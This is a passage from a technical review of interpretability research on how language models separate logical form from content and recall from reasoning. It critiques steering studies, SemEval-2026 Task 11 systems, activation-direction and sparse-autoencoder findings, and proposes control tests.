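Alternatively, the mechanism may always have depended on content. It may combine repetition with the model's associations with each term, and seem purely logical with letters only because letters have few associations. If so, the circuit does well on believable arguments partly because the remaining MLP layers already favour "mortal" after "men".

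The test on unbelievable arguments gives some evidence against the first reading. If the heads outside the circuit only interfered, switching them off should have left the model at least as accurate as before. Instead, the circuit alone did worse than the full model, so some of those heads must help with unbelievable arguments. However, they might only help with something basic, such as processing words, and belief could still interfere through the MLP layers.

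A better test would first find the heads that respond to believability, by comparing arguments that have the same form but differ in believability. If the first reading is right, switching those heads off should raise accuracy on unbelievable arguments to the level for arguments written with letters, and leave accuracy on the letter arguments unchanged. Researchers could also measure how much the suppression head lowers the middle term's score with letters and with familiar words. A content-free mechanism should lower it by about the same amount for "people" as for B. Both tests should include invalid arguments with believable conclusions, since a model that relies on logic should reject them.

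### Steering a model towards logical form

Valentino and colleagues generated about 16,000 syllogisms that vary validity and plausibility independently. The examples they give, all about apples, show the four combinations.

| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. | All apples are fruits. |
| Valid, implausible | All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. | Some apples are institutions. |
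| Invalid, plausible | All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. | All edible fruits are fruits. |
| Invalid, implausible | All apples are institutions. All vegetations are institutions. | All apples are vegetations. |

The models had to judge each argument valid or invalid. Simple classifiers could predict both validity and plausibility from the models' activations, and worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers. The researchers then tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. They calculated the vector by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right answers.

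Their measure of the content effect is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. The second gap can be large even in a model that ignores content. For example, a model that calls every argument valid has a first gap of 0 and a second gap of 100 points, so its content effect is 50.

In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and cut the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4. In Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the content effect from 5.4 to 1.0 but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because they use the best of many steering strengths, apparently chosen on the same arguments used for testing.

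Steering could also lower the measured content effect by correcting a preference for one answer, without changing how belief influences the model. Adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones, as one would expect if the vector mainly changes how willing the model is to answer "valid". The best setting for both Llama 1B and Qwen 7B was to subtract the vector, even though it points from wrong answers towards right ones.

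Two of the eight models, both with 3 billion parameters, didn't improve with a fixed vector. For these, Valentino and colleagues compared each argument's activations with stored activations from arguments labelled valid or invalid. A majority vote among the nearest matches determined which way to steer. In the Llama model, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. In the Qwen model, accuracy didn't change and the content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2.

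The Llama result shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect. But the vote in effect classifies the argument as valid or invalid before steering begins, so the result isn't evidence that steering repairs the model's own reasoning. A fixed steering vector also had mixed effects on other tasks. On PrOntoQA, which uses invented categories, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B.

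### A competition to separate form from content

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made this problem Task 11 of its 2026 edition. In the main English task, systems must judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of its plausibility. One training example has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. Other parts of the competition add irrelevant premises or use up to 12 languages.

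The score combines accuracy with the same kind of content effect that Valentino and colleagues measured:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

With an accuracy of 90 and a content effect of 10, the denominator is 1 + ln(11), or about 3.40, and the score is about 26.5. The same accuracy with no content effect would give a score of 90.

Some of the best results came from systems in which the language model doesn't judge validity. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score for a system that extracts the form of each syllogism, partly with a language model, and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate each sentence into logical notation, then passes the result to a theorem prover. This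 system came 19th of 35.

Other teams relied more on the models. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) took a vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and consulted a logic solver only when the vote was 3 to 2. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples with abstract placeholders in place of real-world entities. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation.

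| Entry | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Table of valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | 96.3% | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Models, with a solver for close votes | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.21 | 39.1 |
| *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | Small models | Not given | Not given | 27.8 |

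The figures for Fu and colleagues are inferred from a perfect score. Akinfaderin and Diallo's figures come from their own tests on the 960 training examples, so they aren't directly comparable with the official result for Kartáč and colleagues.

Attaching a prover can hide a model's own reasoning errors. When Kartáč and colleagues asked their Qwen3 model to judge 500 training examples directly, it got 84.2% right, with a content effect of 14.7. With the prover, accuracy was 95.8% and the content effect was 2.3. When the model had to judge the translated formulas itself, in place of the prover, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the content effect rose to 20.2. Logical notation alone therefore didn't help the model reason, although the formulas still revealed the content through words such as "electronicdevice".

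A solver can also have a large content effect by this measure. Used alone, the solver in FregeLogic had an accuracy of 74.7% and a content effect of 26.3, even though it has no information about whether a conclusion is plausible. A language model often extracted the wrong structure, and such an error usually turns a valid argument into an invalid one. On average, the system got 98% of invalid arguments right but only 52% of valid ones. Accuracy differed by only about 2 points between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity, so nearly all of the "content effect" came from answering "invalid" too often.

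Small differences among the top scores mean little. The English test has only 191 syllogisms, about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility, so a single mistake reduces a perfect score to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that a model with no content bias and 98% accuracy would have a measured content effect of about 2.3 by chance. Only four entries had a content effect significantly different from that of an unbiased model. By the same calculation, an unbiased model as accurate as the model Li and colleagues trained would have a content effect of about 3, more than the 2.15 they report.

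Their result is therefore the best sign in the competition that a model can judge logical form without help from a prover and with little influence from content. It also suggests that practice with abstract symbols can carry over to familiar words, at least in a model trained for this one task. It does not show whether the model uses the same components for both. Researchers could test this by finding the model's circuit on letters and repeating the transfer tests on words, before and after fine-tuning.

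## Whether recall and reasoning contrasts measure ability or prompt form

Many researchers use a quicker method than matching prompts one by one. They collect some questions that seem to need recall and others that seem to need reasoning, and record a model's activity on both. They then subtract the recall average from the reasoning average and call the difference "reasoning". But the subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common. If the reasoning questions are also longer, contain more numbers or end with a different punctuation mark, the difference includes the model's response to those features.

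### Thirty prompts of each kind

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts are puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. They give sentences in a language such as Chickasaw with English translations, and the model has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. Other prompts come in pairs that a GPT-based pipeline built from facts about countries, capitals and continents.

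The researchers identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded differently to the two sets. They then disabled the components linked to each set and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to recall | −15 | −2 |
| Linked to reasoning | −3 | −14 |
| Random, same number | −2 | −2 |

This result has the form of a double dissociation, and the random control counts against general damage as the explanation. But the two sets of prompts may differ in more than the ability they need. Disabling a head that helps the model read lists of foreign words would hurt performance only on the Chickasaw puzzles, even if the head did nothing to infer the grammar.

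The effects are also small in absolute terms. One question out of 30 is 3.3 points, so a fall of 15 points is four or five questions. A fall of 2 points is less than one question, so the figures must be averages over several runs or come from a larger test. The paper doesn't report which, or the accuracy before the ablations.

The sample pair of prompts shows how hard it is to isolate reasoning this way. The recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. These prompts have 6 and 17 words, although Fartale and colleagues describe their prompts as equal in length. The model can also answer the longer prompt without reasoning from the premises, by recalling that Paris is in Europe or copying the only continent in the prompt.

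A false premise, like those in KOR-Bench's counterfactual stories, would help separate inference from recall. The prompt could place France in Africa, but it would also have to mention another continent so that the model couldn't answer by copying the only one named.

Two of the paper's general claims don't match its details. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the methods section describes a single Qwen model, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work. The paper also concludes that early layers support recall and late layers support reasoning. Its own list of consistently specialised layers fits this poorly:

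| Layers | Role in the paper's summary | Listed as recall | Listed as reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Recall | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 7–16 | Mixed | 8 to 15 | None |
| 17–27 | Reasoning | 17, 19, 25 | 18 |

Two of the three reasoning layers, layers 1 and 2, are near the start of the model, while most of the specialised late layers are listed under recall. The model is unlikely to infer Chickasaw grammar in layers 1 and 2. The last token's vector has had little processing by then, so a difference there could easily come from how the prompts end.

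The researchers repeated the analysis on different subsets of the prompts and kept only layers with a stable classification. This guards against chance, but a classification driven by differences in prompt length or punctuation would be just as stable.

### A direction between memory and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used thousands of questions and eight models from four families. For each layer, they calculated

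direction = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on memory questions)

using the vector at the last token of the question. They then measured how far the activations for each question lie along this direction. In the middle layers especially, most reasoning questions fall on the positive side and most memory questions on the negative side.

The questions come from several benchmarks:

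| Questions | Group | Language | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, part R | Reasoning | English | Multiple choice |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | English | Open |
| MGSM, translated maths problems | Reasoning | Ten languages | Open |
| MMLU-Pro, part M | Memory | English | Multiple choice |
| PopQA, factual questions | Memory | English | Open |
| C-Eval, humanities | Memory | Chinese | Multiple choice |

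Neither language nor question format alone explains the separation between the recall and reasoning groups. Both groups include English, other languages, open questions and multiple choice, and the same direction separates the two parts of MMLU-Pro, which share a format. But GSM8K and MGSM consist entirely of maths problems, so numbers are much more common in the reasoning group.

The way the researchers divided MMLU-Pro makes this worse, because their "reasoning" group is partly a calculation group. They asked GPT-4o to score each question from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning) and counted anything above 0.5 as reasoning. The scoring instructions add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values and 0.3 for every calculation step. If GPT-4o follows these rules, the spider question scores the maximum of 1, even though a model has to recall two leg counts to answer it. The general instructions also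 count deductions as reasoning, but their example legal question scores only 0.35, although it needs several steps.

Hong and colleagues report that a question's position along the direction closely follows its GPT-4o score, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B (1 means the two orderings agree completely). Some of this agreement is expected because the scores determined which MMLU-Pro questions went into each average. A direction that only detected numbers would also produce a high correlation. Calculating the correlation only for questions that contain numbers would be a fairer test.

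Programming tasks fall near the boundary between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that programming needs both memory and reasoning, but it could also mean that code resembles neither set of questions.

### What steering along the direction changes

To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers used it for activation steering at every token of a question. They steered towards reasoning for the reasoning sets and towards memory for the memory sets, and chose the steering strength on separate validation questions. The table shows the accuracy gains for the four base models in percentage points.

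| Model | MMLU-Pro M | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro R | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In every model except Mistral, the two largest gains are on the two halves of MMLU-Pro, although the researchers steered the model in opposite directions on them. If steering mainly strengthened reasoning or recall, we would expect more similar gains on the other sets. Steering may partly help with something specific to MMLU-Pro, such as reaching a clear choice within the 200-token limit. Counting the answers with a valid format before and after steering would test this. Steering with a random vector of the same length, tuned in the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the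 best strength.

A comparison of GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic gives better evidence. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 GSM8K problems and creates 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details, so a memorised answer to the original won't work. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, while accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro rose. The two maths sets share a subject and format, so these don't explain the larger drop on GSM-Symbolic. The researchers suggest that the models had seen some GSM8K problems in training and answered them partly from memory.

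However, a memorised solution to a maths problem differs from a recalled fact, though the researchers call both "memory". The direction came from a contrast between maths and facts such as capital cities. The result suggests that pushing along the direction affects problem solving, but it doesn't show that the same process retrieves both facts and memorised solutions.

The researchers also selected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong and whose position along the direction contradicted their GPT-4o score. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0 to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen because it started at 0. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so random guessing would get about 10% right.

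These uncertainties matter more when researchers use the direction to train a model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) calculates a similar direction from multi-step maths problems and factual questions, again at the last token of the prompt. It keeps this direction fixed throughout reinforcement learning and uses it to measure whether a response is closer to reasoning or to memorisation. If the direction partly represents numbers or format, the training signal will too. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question but examines whether it stays the same after training.

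### Features that respond to the language of reasoning

Other researchers look for reasoning in smaller pieces of the model's activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large collection. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the features. Researchers hope to find reasoning features as recognisable as the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

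Researchers usually look for a "reasoning feature" by comparing written reasoning with other text and selecting the features whose activation differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the autoencoders' penalty on activation strength favours features for words that often accompany reasoning over features for the reasoning itself.

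Suppose a word such as "wait" activates one direction with a strength of 1 in every passage. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it varies between passages and is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the autoencoder's penalty reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, "wait" keeps 0.8, while about 95% of the other contributions disappear, assuming they follow a normal distribution. The researchers use this simplified model of an autoencoder to motivate their tests rather than to prove anything about trained autoencoders.

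One definition of a genuine reasoning feature sets three requirements. The feature should respond more to reasoning than to other text. It should not respond to phrases like "let us consider" in text that contains no reasoning. And it should keep responding when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. Then, for each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most activated it into the web text. Across 22 combinations, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the selected features.

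That range includes small effects, because the researchers counted any effect with a Cohen's d of at least 0.2. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. They also kept the largest effect among several ways of inserting the words. Large effects, of 0.8 or more, occurred in 23% to 66% of features in the main results. Even a large effect doesn't prove that a feature responds only to words, because "therefore" normally signals reasoning and a useful feature might respond to it for that reason.

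The next test was for features that hadn't responded to inserted words. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects and to write counterexamples of two kinds:

1. Text without reasoning that brings the feature to at least half of its highest activation on the reasoning samples.
2. A rewording of real reasoning that reduces it to below 5% of that level.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find them. None of the 248 features met the requirements for a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure classified 236 as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "We are given".

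The search for counterexamples is deliberately adversarial, and Gemini also made the final classification. A positive control would make the result more convincing. If the procedure also rejected a well-understood feature, such as one for programming code, it might be too strict. The models were also reading short passages of someone else's reasoning rather than solving problems, so a component that works out an answer may contribute little when the text already contains the steps.

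Ma and colleagues also strengthened three features in Gemma-3-12B while it answered hard maths and science questions. They report minimal changes or lower accuracy, but strengthening one feature cut the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The researchers had added twice the feature's highest normal activation, which may simply have damaged the model.

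Their conclusion applies to single features chosen by this kind of contrast, so reasoning could still involve many features together, or features that combine a word with something more. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to several differently worded prompts that encourage reasoning. As a control, the researchers asked the model to restate a problem step by step and then answer directly, which imitates the format of reasoning without the working. They conclude that the feature doesn't just track format. But stronger activation didn't bring higher accuracy, and they interpret the feature as a signal that the model is in a reasoning mode. Such a signal could lead the model to write out its steps even if the feature performs none of the inference.

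### The last token of the prompt

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum. Recall means retrieving relevant information with little or no transformation. Reasoning means deriving information through intermediate steps such as inference, calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. Most tasks need both, so the paper calls a benchmark "knowledge-centric" or "reasoning-centric" according to which dominates.

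This definition is more realistic than a strict division, but it puts calculation and logic at the same end. It also leaves room for judgement. For example, the knowledge-centric group includes QASC, a set of school science questions designed to make a model combine facts, while the reasoning-centric group includes GPQA, which needs expert scientific knowledge.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the questions from 24 benchmarks, 8 focused on knowledge and 16 on reasoning, without added instructions. At the last token, they measured activation sparsity, meaning how many of the numbers in each layer's vector were close to zero. In the lowest four layers, sparsity varied considerably between benchmarks. Some of the differences were hard to explain by ability. For instance, the sparsest benchmarks included both LogiQA, a logic test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

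They then checked whether features of the prompts could explain the variation:

| Property or change | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | Correlation of 0.43 with sparsity |
| Share of tokens with digits or mathematical symbols | Correlation of −0.09 with sparsity |
| Adjusting for length | Correlation of 0.92 with the original order of benchmarks |
| Adding "Answer:" to every prompt | Correlation of 0.37 with the original order of benchmarks |

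Adjusting for length hardly changed the order, but making every prompt end the same way changed it a great deal and reduced the differences between benchmarks. Much of the original pattern therefore depended on the last token. A benchmark whose questions end with a question mark may look different from one whose questions end with a full stop, even if both need the same abilities.

The difference in sparsity between the knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric groups wasn't statistically significant before the change (p = 0.19) or after it (p = 0.21). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a fifth of the time. With only 24 benchmarks, the test could miss a moderate difference. Still, a reader could easily have concluded from a heatmap of the original measurements that the model processes different kinds of task in different ways.

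This result raises the same concern about the studies by Fartale and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, which also read the model's activity at the last token. However, the result applies to the lowest layers of one model. Hong and colleagues found their clearest separation in the middle layers, where the vector contains more information about the preceding text, so their direction may pass the same control, which would be easy to run.

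### A difference that survived a change of template

Wang and colleagues did find one difference that didn't depend on the prompt's ending. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a model's activations just before it answered. They used two knowledge-centric benchmarks (SciQ for school science and BioMixQA for biomedicine) and two reasoning-centric ones (LogiQA and MathQA). In three models, the classifiers generally worked better on the knowledge-centric questions.

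At first, the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had different templates. The reasoning template included markers for an empty thinking section, while the knowledge template went straight to the answer. The researchers therefore ran all four benchmarks with both templates. Averaged over the models, the classifiers did better on the knowledge-centric questions with either template, so the template can't fully explain the difference.

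The difference is less uniform than the two groups suggest. The table shows how much the classifier's best accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer letter.

| Benchmark | Group | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

SciQ accounts for most of the gap. BioMixQA is closer to both reasoning benchmarks than to SciQ, although in Llama and OLMo the classifiers did little better than guessing on LogiQA and MathQA.

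Difficulty may explain much of this pattern. With standard prompting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets 94.7% of SciQ questions right, 39.9% of BioMixQA and 38.6% of MathQA. Its accuracy on MathQA rises to 83.3% with chain of thought. If the model needs to write out its working to find an answer, we can't expect a classifier to find that answer beforehand. The contrast may therefore separate questions the model can answer immediately from those it can't. If so, a very obscure fact would be grouped with hard maths problems, and 2 + 2 with the capital of France.

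The result is also only correlational. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, and the layer where the answer becomes readable isn't necessarily the layer that computes it. Wang and colleagues state that they didn't test for causes by patching or ablation. Patching the activations that the classifier reads would show whether the model uses them, but, as in the arithmetic studies, the patch might only copy an answer the model had already computed.

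Another of their experiments suggests that the benchmark labels are a poor guide to how a model answers the questions. They replaced the right option in SciQ and MathQA questions with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell in every combination of model, benchmark and prompting method, by a median of 34.6 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by a median of only 1.2 points. The models therefore depend heavily on seeing the right answer among the options. They may solve many MathQA problems partly by choosing the most plausible option, even though the benchmark is labelled reasoning-centric.

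### Checks for a contrast

A contrast that measures an ability should give different results from one that measures the form of the prompt when researchers change the prompts in certain ways:

| Change | If the contrast measures ability | If it measures form |
|---|---|---|
| Give every prompt the same ending | The difference remains | The difference shrinks |
| Add typical reasoning phrases to other text | Little response | Strong response |
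| Reword the reasoning without those phrases | The response remains | The response disappears |
| Ask recall questions in the format of the reasoning set | They still group with recall | They group with reasoning |

Before looking inside the model, researchers could also check whether they can predict which set a question belongs to from its prompt length, number of digits and final token alone. If they can, the sets differ too much in form to support a claim about ability.

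Interventions need a matched comparison too. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studies how models use notes stored in an external memory, and calculates a direction by comparing prompts with and without these notes. It also calculates a control direction using the same questions and facts, but with the facts presented as ordinary context. The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.74 (1 means identical). Yet intervening along the memory direction shifted answers by −2.30 on prompts with stored notes and by +1.02 on prompts with ordinary context. The control direction had almost no effect on the prompts with stored notes. A recall and reasoning study could use a similar control, in which only the need for inference changes.

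Ablating one random head is not enough of a baseline. In one experiment from *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), switching off a selected head reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of three random heads from early layers, switched off one at a time, two had very little effect on accuracy, but the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The researchers draw no conclusion about the selected head and recommend comparing it with 10 to 20 random heads from similar layers and checking whether the model still answers in the right format.

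Ablating random heads also harms some models more than others. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating selected heads in Qwen3 lowered accuracy far more than ablating random ones. In Mistral, both kinds of ablation lowered accuracy sharply. Researchers therefore need a random baseline for each model they test.

Finally, the sets should separate calculation from logic. The curvature edit harmed arithmetic but had little effect on logic, so a "reasoning" set that combines them may average over different processes. Researchers could include questions with and without numbers in both groups:

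| | With numbers | Without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How many legs does a spider have? | What is the capital of France? |
| Reasoning | What is 3×8 + 2×6? | A is true, and A implies B. Is B true? |

If the spider question falls on the same side as the sum, the contrast is probably detecting numbers. If the model also represents the two questions without numbers similarly, there is little reason to call the direction "reasoning".
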